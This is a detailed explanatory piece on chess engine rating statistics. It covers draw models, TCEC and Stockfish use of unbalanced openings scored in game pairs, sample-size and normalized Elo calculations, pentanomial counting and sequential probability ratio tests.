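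Laskos, in *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws*, took a different route that needs no ratings at all. If *w*, *d* and *l* are the shares of wins, draws and losses in a match, both models are cases of one formula:

$$d^{\,a} = C \times w \times l$$

The Rao–Kupper model has *a* = 1 and the Davidson model has *a* = 2. Laskos had four engines play 48 matches of 1,000 games each, in five series. Within each series, one engine searched a fixed number of moves ahead while its opponent's search depth varied, which produced rating gaps from nearly zero to many hundreds of points. The fitted values of *a* were 1.64, 1.94, 1.96, 2.17 and 2.48, averaging 2.04.

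In two matches from the last series, Stockfish's search depth changed while Houdini's stayed fixed. Houdini won 241 games, drew 380 and lost 379 in one, and won 41, drew 235 and lost 724 in the other. From these results, Davidson's formula estimates that equally strong engines would draw 39% and 41% of their games, which is close to the single value the model requires. Rao–Kupper gives 39% and 50%, because it predicts that draws disappear much faster than they do when one side is far stronger.

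Shawul objected to the method, saying that the data set was small, the exponent was unstable, and only a test on unseen games can compare models properly. The exponent does vary, but none of the five values is near 1, so the case against Rao–Kupper looks solid for these engines. Choosing between Davidson and Glenn–David is harder. In a later thread, *Empirically Logistic ELO model better suited than Gaussi*, Laskos again ruled out Rao–Kupper but not Glenn–David. He preferred Davidson because engine scores seemed to follow the logistic curve better than the normal one, but he warned that the best draw model depends on the engine and the time limit. The normal curve would be right if a game's result came from many small errors added together. The programmer H. G. Muller suggested that the single worst error may decide most games, in which case there is no strong reason to expect a normal curve.

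Matches between top engines reveal little about whether the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model handles draws better. Across Schröder's ten matches from 2026, Rao–Kupper implies that equal engines would draw 72% to 77% of their games, and Davidson's estimates are equally steady at 69% to 74%. The two models differ clearly only when the gap in strength is large, a case fewer people care about. On Arena votes, where gaps are modest, Rao–Kupper fit slightly better.

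CCRL was still using BayesElo for its blitz list in May 2026. The choice of rating program matters more there than on a short list of top engines, because a single draw setting has to cover programs that rarely draw and programs that usually do. Changing the rating program wouldn't fix everything, though. Hair's *ELOStat, Ordo, and Bayeselo* tested three rating programs on three databases of engine games, and none of the programs matched its own model's predictions.

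A fixed draw setting causes the same problem with human players. Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician who devised the Glicko rating systems, shows in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) how the usual models fall short when stronger players draw more often. He replaced the fixed tie parameter with one that depends on the two players' strength, and applied the new model to games from the US Chess Opens of 2006 to 2019. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), he thinks that systems which treat a draw as half a win and half a loss may produce stagnant ratings, especially for elite players. An engine list with one draw setting has the same weakness, because it predicts the same draw rate for two beginners' programs as for two copies of Stockfish.

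## What do forced, unbalanced openings change?

Forced, unbalanced openings cut the draws between top engines from about nine games in ten to about half, and they make the stronger engine's Elo lead three or four times as large. An organiser picks starting positions that clearly favour one side, usually White, and the engines play each position twice with colours swapped. The method works best when White's edge is close to the drawing margin of about one pawn. Both games usually end in draws if the edge is much smaller, and White usually wins both if it is much larger.

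### One opening, two games

The procedure has four steps.

1. The organiser chooses an opening that leaves White about a pawn ahead. White then wins about half the games between equal engines, and Black almost never wins, so Black plays for a draw.
2. Engine A takes White and engine B takes Black.
3. The engines play the same opening again with colours swapped.
4. The organiser adds up the two results. An engine that scores 1.5 or 2 points wins the game pair, and a score of 1–1 leaves the pair level.

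The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running online tournament, ends each season with a "superfinal" of 100 games, or 50 such pairs. In 2025 Stockfish met Leela Chess Zero. The blog post *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes four pairs that between them cover the usual outcomes:

| Opening | Stockfish had White | Leela had White | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
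| Old Benoni | Stockfish won | draw | Stockfish, 1.5–0.5 |
| French, normal variation | draw | Leela won | Leela, 1.5–0.5 |
| Caro-Kann, advance | draw | draw | 1–1 |
| French Winawer, advance | Stockfish won | Leela won | 1–1 |

Stockfish won the Old Benoni pair because it turned White's edge into a win and also defended successfully as Black. The Caro-Kann and Winawer pairs both ended 1–1, but neither engine won as White in the Caro-Kann, while both did in the Winawer.

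Swapping colours is essential with unbalanced openings. In the forum thread *fair drawless chess* (Muller and Pohl, 2024), one participant calls single games from these openings a lottery, because the result depends on who gets the good side. Another participant, H. G. Muller, describes a way to keep single games fair: one player chooses a nearly won opening, the other chooses which side to play, and a draw counts as a win for Black. This method relies on the players to find a position with even chances, whereas playing each opening twice with colours swapped gives each engine the same advantage once.

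### Why about one pawn works best

In the one-pawn model of a chess game, a side wins only if the errors add up to more than a pawn in its favour. An opening edge for White counts as an error that Black has already made. Suppose engine A is better than engine B by 0.1 pawns on average, and the net error has a standard deviation of half a pawn. From an even position, they draw 95% of their games. In the table, only the opening changes.

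| White's edge in pawns | Games drawn | A wins the pair | B wins the pair | Two draws | One win each | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 7% | 3% | 90% | under 1% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 19% | 9% | 69% | 2% | 17 |
| 1 | 50% | 34% | 18% | 24% | 24% | 28 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 19% | 9% | 2% | 70% | 17 |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 1% | under 1% | 95% | 4 |

When the opening gives White an edge of one pawn, about half the pairs have a winner, compared with a tenth from an even position. A's lead grows from 8 to 28 points, although neither engine has changed. Larger edges reduce draws further, but A's lead shrinks again because in most pairs each engine wins its game as White, which ties the pair.

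Engine testers argued over unbalanced openings in 2018, in the forum thread *Drawkiller Openings Project*. Dann Corbit gave the extreme example of an opening that begins 1.f3 e5 2.g4, after which Black mates on the next move. Every pair of games from that position ends 1–1, even if one engine is far stronger, so a very unbalanced opening makes the weaker engine look better than it is. Another participant, Michel, replied that nobody should choose such a large bias. He cited Kai Laskos's calculations that the best bias is about equal to BayesElo's draw setting. At that setting, White wins half the games between equal engines in BayesElo's Rao–Kupper model, the same as with a one-pawn edge in the model above.

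Corbit agreed, but thought testers did at least as much harm by taking openings from drawn games. Many of these positions are draws almost regardless of how the engines play, so a strong engine ends up drawing with a weak one. He thought the hard part was distinguishing these positions, and those already won for one side, from positions where the result depends on how the engines play.

### Pohl's search for unbalanced human openings

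Pohl first tried to solve the problem with positions he built himself. His Drawkiller openings put the two kings in opposite corners, which makes quiet games rare. The moves that lead to these positions are legal, but Pohl admits they are silly. One forum member called them losing blunders that nobody in their right mind would agree to play.

Pohl concluded that many chess fans would not accept constructed positions, so he turned to moves that people had played. For the latest version, described in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, he took games from a large commercial database in which both players were rated at least 2,200, cut them off after six or eight moves, and kept only positions with both queens on the board. He then had the engine KomodoDragon evaluate each position for ten seconds, which took about 80 days of computing. The least unbalanced six-move set, with an edge of +0.85 to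 +0.94 on that engine's scale, contains 6,696 of 185,983 lines, or under 4%.

He tested the sets in matches between Stockfish 16 and Torch, Chess.com's engine. The first two rows below come from normal opening books and the other five from his larger eight-move sets.

| White's edge | Games | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses | Share drawn | Stockfish's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal book (8moves) | 1,000 | 64 | 916 | 20 | 91.6% | 15 |
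| Normal book (Feobos) | 1,000 | 78 | 911 | 11 | 91.1% | 24 |
| +0.80 to +0.99 | 3,000 | 1,008 | 1,654 | 338 | 55.1% | 80 |
| +0.85 to +1.04 | 3,000 | 1,097 | 1,453 | 450 | 48.4% | 77 |
| +0.90 to +1.09 | 3,000 | 1,161 | 1,336 | 503 | 44.5% | 78 |
| +0.95 to +1.14 | 3,000 | 1,222 | 1,205 | 573 | 40.2% | 77 |
| +1.00 to +1.19 | 3,000 | 1,289 | 1,057 | 654 | 35.2% | 75 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from switching from normal openings to the mildest unbalanced set. With more unbalanced openings, draws fell from 55% to 35%, and 597 more games had a winner. Stockfish won 281 more games and lost 316 more, and its lead fell from 80 points to 75. The one-pawn model predicts about the same drop, although a change this small could also be chance.

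Pohl advises testers to keep draws between 45% and 60% and to switch to a milder set of openings if draws fall below 45%. Below that, he says, too many pairs of games end with one win each, which shrinks the gaps between engines. This happened in his smaller eight-move sets, where the lead dropped from 92 points at 43% draws to 67 at 33%. The lead shrank much less over that range in the larger sets, but going below 45% didn't help there either.

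Sets of openings with similar draw rates can separate two engines by different margins, so aiming for 45–60% draws is not enough to make a set informative. Pohl's *Anti Draw Openings* compares seven kinds of unbalanced opening in matches between Stockfish 15 and KomodoDragon 3.1. On four normal books, the engines drew 88.7% of their games on average and Stockfish led by 30 points. In two sets that stopped Black from castling kingside, they drew about 45% and Stockfish led by 56 and 68 points. In a set that removed one of Black's edge pawns, they drew almost the same share, but Stockfish led by 110.

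A likely reason is that Pohl sorted the missing-pawn openings by the size of White's edge, but not the no-castling ones. Losing the right to castle may barely hurt Black in some positions and lose the game in others. Half the openings could then lead to two draws each and the other half to two wins for White, which gives a draw rate of 50% and no information about which engine is stronger.

Andreas Strangmüller, an independent tester, got a similar benefit from unbalanced openings on a machine with 40 processor cores. He ran Stockfish 13 with 32 threads against the same program with 16. On normal openings, the engines drew 92.3% of their games and the 32-thread version led by 20 points. On unbalanced Drawkiller openings, they drew 51.7% and the 32-thread version led by 64 points.

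### From checkers to the TCEC

Checkers players faced frequent draws before computers did. Masters can usually hold a draw from the normal starting position, and in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Since the 1930s, major American tournaments have chosen the first three moves at random from a set of cards called ballots. Opponents play each ballot twice, swapping sides, and the organisers leave out openings that lose at once. Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship, a rival to TCEC that began in 2017, also has engines play prescribed openings from both sides.

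TCEC used prescribed openings for years before it began to use strongly biased ones. Hair (2014), in *The Superfinal*, says he picked positions for that year's final because the leading engines disagreed about them, and avoided any that heavily favoured one side. Jeroen Noomen, who later chose the openings, still mostly picked ones with only a slight edge in Season 14. Vassilis (2019), in *Opening selection for the TCEC 14 superfinal*, quotes him as expecting most evaluations to lie between +0.25 and +0.65. In the previous five finals, 22% to 38% of the games had a winner, and Noomen thought the 38% would be very hard to beat.

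As engines improved, such openings stopped working. Noomen (2021), in *Opening selection TCEC 20 superfinal*, mentions a match in which Stockfish and Leela chose their own opening moves and drew all 100 games. From Season 18 on, he used much riskier lines. According to the chess news site Chessdom, he did so because a game was almost certain to end in a draw if Leela's evaluation at the end of the prescribed moves was +0.30 or lower. For Season 22, Chessdom reports, he aimed for +0.35 to +0.50. These figures use Leela's scale of the time, so they aren't comparable with Pohl's.

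Season 20 worked as a small experiment, because Noomen arranged the openings from the mildest to the most biased. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who later helped to choose the openings, reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela each won five of the first 70 games. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30, and Leela won three. The share of decisive games rose from 14% to 40%, and the difference between the engines appeared only once the openings were lopsided enough. Sadler thought Stockfish pulled ahead because it was better at both converting good positions and defending bad ones.

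Noomen took the 50 lines for Season 28 from games by famous grandmasters and from Pohl's human openings, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). His helpers analysed each candidate for 7 to 10 minutes on a computer running 512 threads. Organisers of the lower leagues use milder openings, and TCEC's *Openings FAQ* lists their aims as wide variety, fewer than 80% draws, and few pairs in which the same colour wins twice.

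### Results before and after the change

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists every final that Stockfish has won. The averages below cover the 18 of those finals that had 100 games.

| Seasons | Openings | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Losses | Stockfish's lead in wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 11–14 and 16 (2016–2019) | mostly mild | 17.7 | 75.8 | 6.5 | 11.2 |
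| 18–24 (2020–2023) | riskier | 21.3 | 68.0 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| 25–29 (2023–2026) | riskier | 34.0 | 45.6 | 20.4 | 13.6 |

Draws fell from 81 in Season 16 to 36 in Season 29, when Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless by 41 wins to 23. Yet Stockfish's lead barely grew, because it lost about three times as many games as before. The riskier openings may still have helped, because the challengers had also become stronger, and without those openings the lead might have shrunk almost to nothing, as it did in the match with 100 draws. The averages can't separate the effect of the openings from that of stronger engines and faster hardware.

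Counting pairs shows the openings' effect more clearly. The pair result for Season 20 comes from the Chessprogramming wiki's *TCEC Season 20*. The results for Seasons 25 to 28 come from the blog that supplied the four example pairs, in *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023), *Season 26 superfinal statistics* (2024), *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) and the Season 28 summary.

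| Season | Year it ended | Wins–draws–losses for Stockfish | Pairs won–lost | Level pairs, two draws | Level pairs, one win each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2021 | 14–78–8 | 10–4 | 32 | 4 |
| 25 | 2023 | 27–50–23 | 9–5 | 18 | 18 |
| 26 | 2024 | 31–52–17 | 19–5 | 14 | 12 |
| 27 | 2025 | 35–47–18 | 21–4 | 11 | 14 |
| 28 | 2025 | 36–43–21 | 19–5 | 10 | 16 |

In Season 28, Stockfish lost 21 games but only five pairs, so it won the return game in most of those openings. It won both games in one pair because Leela ran out of time in a level position, probably due to a bug.

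Seasons 25 and 26 had almost the same number of draws, but 24 pairs had a winner in Season 26 and only 14 in Season 25. If every opening in Season 25 had given White an even chance of a win or a draw, about 25 of the 50 pairs would have had a winner. A shortfall of 11 is unlikely to be chance, so Season 25's opening book probably contained many openings that were too mild or too strong.

The openings in Season 29 may have been too unbalanced, as the final draw rate of 36% is well below Pohl's lower limit of 45%. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists the first half of the match game by game. Stockfish won eight pairs, Reckless won one, and 16 were level. In 11 of the level pairs each engine won a game, and in the other five both games were draws. White won both games in the Owen Defence and in two lines of the King's Indian, for example, while Black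 won both in a sharp gambit line of the Vienna Game.

The same openings looked better in an amateur replay with other engines. Kovaci, in *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, reports that White won 50% of 1,196 games, Black won 2%, and 48% were draws. That is close to the ideal average, but it doesn't show how many individual openings were about equally likely to end in a White win or a draw.

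### Stockfish releases measured in pairs

The Stockfish project now reports the strength of a new release in game pairs won as well as Elo points. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

The Elo gain and the pair ratio are easier to reconcile when level pairs are included. A gain of 46 Elo points corresponds to a score of about 56.6%. If nearly every decisive pair ended 1.5–0.5, and if both figures come from the same test, then Stockfish 18 won about 35 of every 100 pairs, lost 9 and drew level in 56. On the same assumptions, with a ratio of exactly three to one, Stockfish 19 won about 38, lost 13 and drew level in half.

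A ratio of four to one sounds like a much bigger improvement than 46 Elo points because it leaves out the level pairs, just as win odds leave out ties. On the Elo scale, that ratio would be a gap of 241 points. Both numbers depend on the openings and the time limit, so readers need to know those to interpret them. The project wrote "up to" because the gain was smaller under some of the conditions it tested.

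### Ratings from different books do not mix

Unbalanced openings widen the rating gaps between engines, so a rating list that mixes them with normal openings can be misleading. In *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (Schüle and Kaufman, 2021), Werner Schüle of the CEGT rating group asked why mixing them would matter if the engines play every opening from both sides. Kaufman answered that the rating differences would depend mostly on how many games each engine had played with each kind of opening book. For example, a new top engine would get a much higher rating if testers happened to use mostly unbalanced openings for it.

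In Pohl's results, Stockfish 16 led Torch by 15 to 24 points on normal books and by about 80 on unbalanced ones. A list that mixed the two could put the lead almost anywhere between those figures.

Kaufman did not object to unbalanced openings if everyone used them, or if all engines played the same mixture. He thought this unrealistic for a group whose testers choose their own openings. Consistency is easier for a list with one tester, such as Pohl's, or a project with one testing system, such as Stockfish's.

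### Openings that are already won

Another complaint is that some positions in the books are so bad for Black that no engine could save them. A user called PavelChess tested this for Stockfish's own testing book in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion on the project's development site. He had two copies of Stockfish play 1,000 games from the book's first 500 positions, one examining up to 200,000 positions per move and the other up to 100,000. The copy with the higher limit won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462.

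He reasoned that a copy with twice the computation should hold any position that can be held. It lost 122 times, so he concluded that about a quarter of the 500 openings were too lopsided. He suggested removing these openings because typical improvements to Stockfish could never affect their results. Such improvements are worth 0.5 to 2 Elo points, far less than a doubling of computation.

A project member replied that the team was already tracking how sharp the book's positions were and saw no urgent need to change the book. Another said to make a better book and test it against the current one using the project's standard procedure.

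The 122 losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because they would occur even if no opening in the book were lost for Black. Suppose all 500 openings gave White the same 1.07-pawn edge, and the copy with more computation were better by 0.41 pawns on average. With a standard deviation of half a pawn, the one-pawn model then predicts 416 wins and 122 losses, exactly as in the match. The copy would lose about a quarter of its games as Black through ordinary errors, and the openings it lost would differ if the match were repeated. To find out which positions are lost, a tester would have to replay each one many times and see whether White always wins.

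It is hard to know in advance how unbalanced an opening is. The openings early in the Season 20 final were supposed to be the most balanced, but Sadler describes one in which White won both games. Stockfish needs a very deep search to find White's clear advantage there, so a quick evaluation would have rated the line playable.

### A ceiling at 75%

If White never loses, the best an engine can do in a pair of games is to win as White and draw as Black. This limits its score to 75%, or a lead of 191 Elo points, however much better it is than its opponent.

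The Premier Division of TCEC Season 20, which decides who reaches the final, came close to this limit with a new high-bias book. Leela won 24 of its 28 games as White and none as Black, scoring 38 points out of 56, or 68%. Winning every game as White and drawing every game as Black would have given it only 42. Sadler had mixed feelings about the book, because he wanted the two leading engines to have to work harder for their places in the final.

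The 75% limit matters less for close rivals, because normal openings limit their scores much more. Stockfish and Torch drew 91.6% of their games on one normal book, and at that draw rate the best possible score is 54%, a lead of 29 Elo points. Against much weaker opponents, a strong engine can score above 75% because it can sometimes win from the bad side. Stockfish got 2 of its 24 wins in that Premier Division as Black.

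Scoring pairs instead of games also allows higher scores, since an engine that won every pair 1.5–0.5 would get 100% rather than 75%. Pohl publishes a second version of his rating list that counts such a pair as one win, the same as a 2–0 pair, and he considers this the most natural way to use unbalanced openings. Scoring TCEC's Season 28 final this way raises Stockfish's result from 57.5% to 64%, and its lead from 53 points to 100. These figures are on yet another scale, however, and Pohl keeps the two lists separate.

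### Could engines get worse at normal chess?

Stockfish's developers accept a change if the modified engine wins enough test games, and by 2024 they were running those tests with unbalanced openings. A change that helps the engine defend bad positions could therefore pass even if it made the engine slightly worse in quiet, level ones.

The available results don't show that testing on unbalanced openings has made Stockfish weaker from ordinary ones. Stockfish 17 still beat Stockfish 14 comfortably in the project's matches from ordinary openings. Stockfish might have improved more if it had been tested on a normal book, but any loss is smaller than the gains. The two kinds of opening also test overlapping skills, since an engine that goes wrong in a level position soon has to defend a worse one.

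The harm would be hard to detect with a normal opening book anyway. Stockfish 16 lost only 20 of its 1,000 games against Torch on one normal book and 11 on the other, so a slightly weaker version would probably lose only a few more.

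## How many comparisons does it take to detect a real gap?

The number of comparisons needed depends on how far above 50% the better system's true score is and on how much single results vary. Detecting a 5-point Elo gap takes about 37,900 comparisons if none end in ties, and about 15,200 if 60% do. Chess testers need fewer games because they count results in pairs and stop a test once the evidence is strong enough.

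### The sample-size formula

A test can wrongly name a winner between two equal systems, or it can miss a real gap. The usual convention allows a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second. A test that misses a gap of a given size 20% of the time has 80% power to detect it.

Suppose the better system's true score is *s* and one result has a standard deviation of σ. Over N comparisons, the observed score has a standard error of σ/√N. To be significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The observed score also varies around *s*, and it has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true score must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from 50%:

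$$s - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2.80\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{(s - \tfrac{1}{2})^2}$$

Forgetting the 0.84 lowers the constant from 7.85 to 3.84, and the test then misses a real gap of the planned size half the time.

The gap is squared in the formula, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many comparisons. The variance σ² is largest, at 0.25, when the systems are equal and there are no ties. A participant in the forum thread *An objective test process for the rest of us?* calculates that the total score of a 26-game match has a standard deviation of at most about 2.5 points, or about 2 with a normal share of draws. For nearly equal systems with tie rate *t*, a tie is at the average and a decisive result is half a point away from it, so σ² = (1 − *t*)/4.

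Small samples can produce large gaps by chance. *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, a set of engine matches from 2026, includes two builds of the same version of the engine Caissa, compiled for different processors. One scored 34% and the other 46%, each over 40 games. Two builds of the engine Berserk scored 76% and 64%. The tester attributed both differences to noise, which is plausible because a difference of 12 percentage points between two 40-game samples is only 1 to 1.5 standard errors.

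The formula applies to direct comparisons between two systems. If A and B are each compared only with a third system, each needs twice as many comparisons as a direct test between A and B would, because the errors in both scores add up. The total is therefore four times as many.

### Do ties help or hurt?

Ties reduce the variance of the scores, which lowers the number of comparisons needed, but they can also pull the average score towards 50%, which raises that number. Which effect is larger depends on what stays the same as the tie rate rises.

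| Tie rate | Comparisons to detect a 5-point Elo gap | Decisive comparisons the better system wins | Comparisons to detect 55–45 win odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37,900 | 50.7% | 785 |
| 20% | 30,300 | 50.9% | 980 |
| 60% | 15,200 | 51.8% | 1,960 |
| 90% | 3,800 | 57.2% | 7,850 |

In the second and third columns, the score stays at 50.7%, a gap of 5 Elo points. More ties make this gap easier to detect because the results vary less. But the better system then has to win a larger share of the decisive comparisons to keep the same score.

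In the last column, the better system wins 55% of the decisive comparisons at every tie rate, so its lead under the half-win rule shrinks as ties become more common. The test requires about 785 decisive comparisons whatever the tie rate, so ties only add to the total. At a tie rate of 90%, the total is about 7,850 comparisons.

Stockfish's list of frequently asked questions gives an example of the first case, a match in which one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. The project calls this a convincing win with a small Elo difference. The score is 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo points. With the same score over 100 games without draws, the lead would be only 1.7 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. With the draws, it is about 3.7, because equal engines are very unlikely to split their decisive games 19 to 2. Engine testers often report this evidence as the "likelihood of superiority",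 and the formula for it in the forum thread *Type I error in LOS based early stopping rule* uses only wins and losses.

The fixed-odds case better describes AI systems that tie more often as they converge. Suppose two systems improve until they answer most prompts equally well, while the remaining prompts separate them as before. The win odds stay the same, ties increase, and the score moves towards 50%. The fixed-score case would require the better system to win a growing share of the decisive comparisons as the two systems became more alike, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

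Detecting a gap also takes more comparisons when the systems are more evenly matched on the prompts that don't end in ties. At a 60% tie rate, detecting a system that wins 52.5% of decisive comparisons takes about 7,850 comparisons in total, four times as many as detecting one that wins 55%.

Strong chess engines fall between the two cases, because the better engine's win odds rise while its Elo lead shrinks. In the one-pawn model, halving both engines' errors raises the number of games needed to detect the lead from about 270 to 800. This supports Laskos's point that engines become harder to tell apart in longer games.

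On Arena, the smaller gaps between systems affect the number of votes needed more than ties do. The gap between first and tenth place has fallen from about 70 points to 29, so a direct comparison of two systems that far apart in rank would now need between five and six times as many votes at the same tie rate.

The fixed-score column is still the right one for reading a published result. If two pairs of systems each have a 5-point gap over the same number of direct comparisons, the gap is better established for the pair with more ties.

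### Normalized Elo

Two matches with the same Elo gap can need very different numbers of games, so the Elo gap alone is a poor guide to planning a test. Normalized Elo solves this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation of one result:

$$\text{normalized Elo} = 347.4 \times \frac{s - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sigma}$$

The constant, 800 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for small gaps when there are no ties. The mathematician Michel Van den Bergh wrote a paper on the measure, which Chess Programming Wiki's *Playing Strength* lists in its references. Substituting it into the sample-size formula gives

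$$N \approx \frac{947{,}000}{(\text{normalized Elo})^2}$$

The tie rate no longer appears, because the standard deviation already includes its effect.

Uski (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, posted the results of a test between a development build of Stockfish from 30 November 2025 and the older Stockfish 17. The new build won 1,605 games, lost 1,012 and drew 2,285, for a total of 4,902. The games were also counted as 2,451 pairs:

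| Points the new build scored in the pair | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 0 | 183 | 1,495 | 770 | 3 |

The score is 56.05% whichever way the games are counted, a lead of 42 Elo points. Only the variance differs.

Counted game by game, the variance is the average squared result minus the squared average:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1605 + 2285/4}{4902} - 0.5605^2 = 0.1298, \qquad \sigma = 0.360$$

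Normalized Elo is then 347.4 × 0.0605/0.360, or about 58.

For pairs, the observation is the average score of the two games, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1:

$$\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2 = \frac{183 \times 0.25^2 + 1495 \times 0.5^2 + 770 \times 0.75^2 + 3}{2451} - 0.5605^2 = 0.0209$$

Each pair takes two games, so the variance has to be doubled to compare it with the single-game figure. Doubling gives a variance of 0.0419, a standard deviation of 0.205 and a normalized Elo of 102.7, the same as in Uski's post.

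| | Game by game | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per game | 0.130 | 0.042 |
| Normalized Elo | 58 | 103 |
| 95% margin on the 42-point lead | ±7.1 | ±4.0 |
| Games needed to detect such a lead | 280 | 90 |

Counting in pairs cuts the number of games needed by a factor of about 3.1, without any change to the games the engines play.

The 42-point figure probably came from an unfinished test. Two days later, another forum member quoted 40.5 points, with a margin of 1.3, for what seems to be the same match-up. The two figures agree within the margins of error.

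### Why five outcomes are better than three

A single game has three possible outcomes, so testers call the game-by-game method trinomial. A pair of games has five possible scores, and the method that counts those scores is called pentanomial. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes the pentanomial model as saving substantial computing time on Fishtest, the site that runs the project's test games on volunteers' computers.

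The saving comes from unbalanced openings, where the two results in a pair often cancel out. In Uski's test, 183 + 770 = 953 pairs had exactly one draw. The remaining 1,332 draws make up 666 pairs with two draws each, so the other 829 level pairs must have had one win for each engine. The game-by-game method counts those 1,658 decisive games as noise. The pair method counts them as 829 scores of one half, which add little noise because they are close to the average.

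This subtraction also helps in reading other reports. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) quotes the results of a 50,000-game match in which one copy of Stockfish could look up perfect play in endgames. The report gives a "DrawRatio" of 57.40%, but a forum member worked out that this is the share of game pairs that finished level, and only 44.95% of the games were draws. Of the 14,349 level pairs, 6,049 had two draws and 8,300 had one win each.

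Pairing mattered less when the openings were more balanced. In the forum thread *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, Van den Bergh, posting as Michel (2019), found that the variance was 15% lower when games were counted in pairs. Laskos found a 17% reduction in a smaller test, compared with 68% in Uski's test.

It was unclear at first whether the 15% came from uneven openings in the book or from two closely related engines playing similar games from the same position. In an extreme case of similar play, Laskos found that two identical copies of Stockfish searching a fixed number of positions repeat the same game, so that every pair is exactly level. Michel estimated that uneven openings could explain the effect if White's advantage varied between openings with a standard deviation of about 81 Elo points. Laskos then had Stockfish play itself 100 times from each of 100 randomly chosen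 openings, and found a standard deviation of roughly 70 points after allowing for noise. Michel later calculated 72 from a larger set of games and concluded that the uneven openings fully explained the correlation, at least in that data.

In the one-pawn model, testers lose most of the benefit of unbalanced openings if they analyse the results as single games instead of pairs. If the net error has a standard deviation of half a pawn, it takes about 800 games from even positions to detect an engine that is better by 0.1 pawns. Openings with a one-pawn edge for White lower this to about 620 games if the tester ignores the pairs, and to about 300 if the tester analyses the games in pairs.

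### What 100 games can show

A match of 100 games has 80% power to detect a gap of about 97 normalized Elo points. The equivalent gap in ordinary Elo points depends on the spread of the results. With the spread in Uski's test, it is about 70 points if the tester counts single games and about 40 if they count pairs of games.

The 100-game TCEC superfinal can therefore reliably separate only engines that are at least that far apart. In Season 25, Stockfish won nine pairs and lost five. Equal engines would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in five, so Stockfish's title doesn't show that it was the stronger engine. In Seasons 26 and 28, Stockfish won 19 pairs and lost five, and equal engines would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

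Stockfish's developers need to detect gaps of only an Elo point or two. According to the project, measuring gaps this small accurately usually takes tens of thousands of games.

### Why stopping early causes false positives

The sample-size formula assumes that the tester fixes N in advance and looks at the result once. *Early stopping in A/B testing* (Trencseni, 2020) lists the steps of this protocol and examines what happens if the tester keeps checking the data before reaching N.

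Suppose two systems are equal and the tester stops and declares a winner as soon as a check shows a lead of 1.96 standard errors. With one check, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is 5%. It is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, because each check is another chance for a random lead to reach the threshold. With no limit on the number of games, a tester who keeps checking is certain to find a "significant" winner eventually.

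It is easy to draw conclusions too early from engine matches and votes, because the results arrive one at a time and the running score is always visible. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* calls conclusions from an unfinished test statistically meaningless.

### The sequential test

The solution is a test designed for continuous checking, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester names two hypotheses about the gap, for example that a change to an engine is worth 0.5 points or 2.5 points. After each batch of games, the software calculates how probable the results so far are under each hypothesis. The test ends when the results are at least 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

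The number 19 is 0.95/0.05, which comes from the 5% error rates. It limits false positives even though the tester checks the results after every batch. Any sequence of games that ends with the ratio at 19 or more in favour of the larger gain is at least 19 times as probable under the larger gain as under the smaller one. The total probability of all such sequences can't exceed 1 under the larger gain, so it can't exceed 1/19, or about 5%, under the smaller one.

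Testers use the natural logarithm of the ratio, called the LLR. The logarithm of 19 is 2.94, which is why Stockfish's test reports show bounds of −2.94 and 2.94. For small gaps, a good approximation is

$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{N\,(b - a)\,(2x - a - b)}{2 \times 347.4^2}$$

where *a* and *b* are the two hypotheses and *x* is the gain measured so far, all in normalized Elo. The evidence favours the larger gain whenever *x* is above the midpoint between *a* and *b*.

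A patch from November 2024, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241122-2229* (2024), changed one number in how Stockfish evaluates captures. It had to pass two tests. The first, at 10 seconds a game with bounds of 0 and 2, took 63,776 games. The second, at 60 seconds a game with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5, took 156,960 games, with 39,999 wins, 39,435 losses and 77,526 draws. Its five pair counts were 96, 16,965, 43,803, 17,511 and 105.

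These counts give a lead of 1.2 Elo points, or 2.63 normalized. The formula then gives

$$\text{LLR} \approx \frac{156{,}960 \times 2 \times (5.27 - 3)}{241{,}400} \approx 2.95$$

which matches the reported value and is just past the bound.

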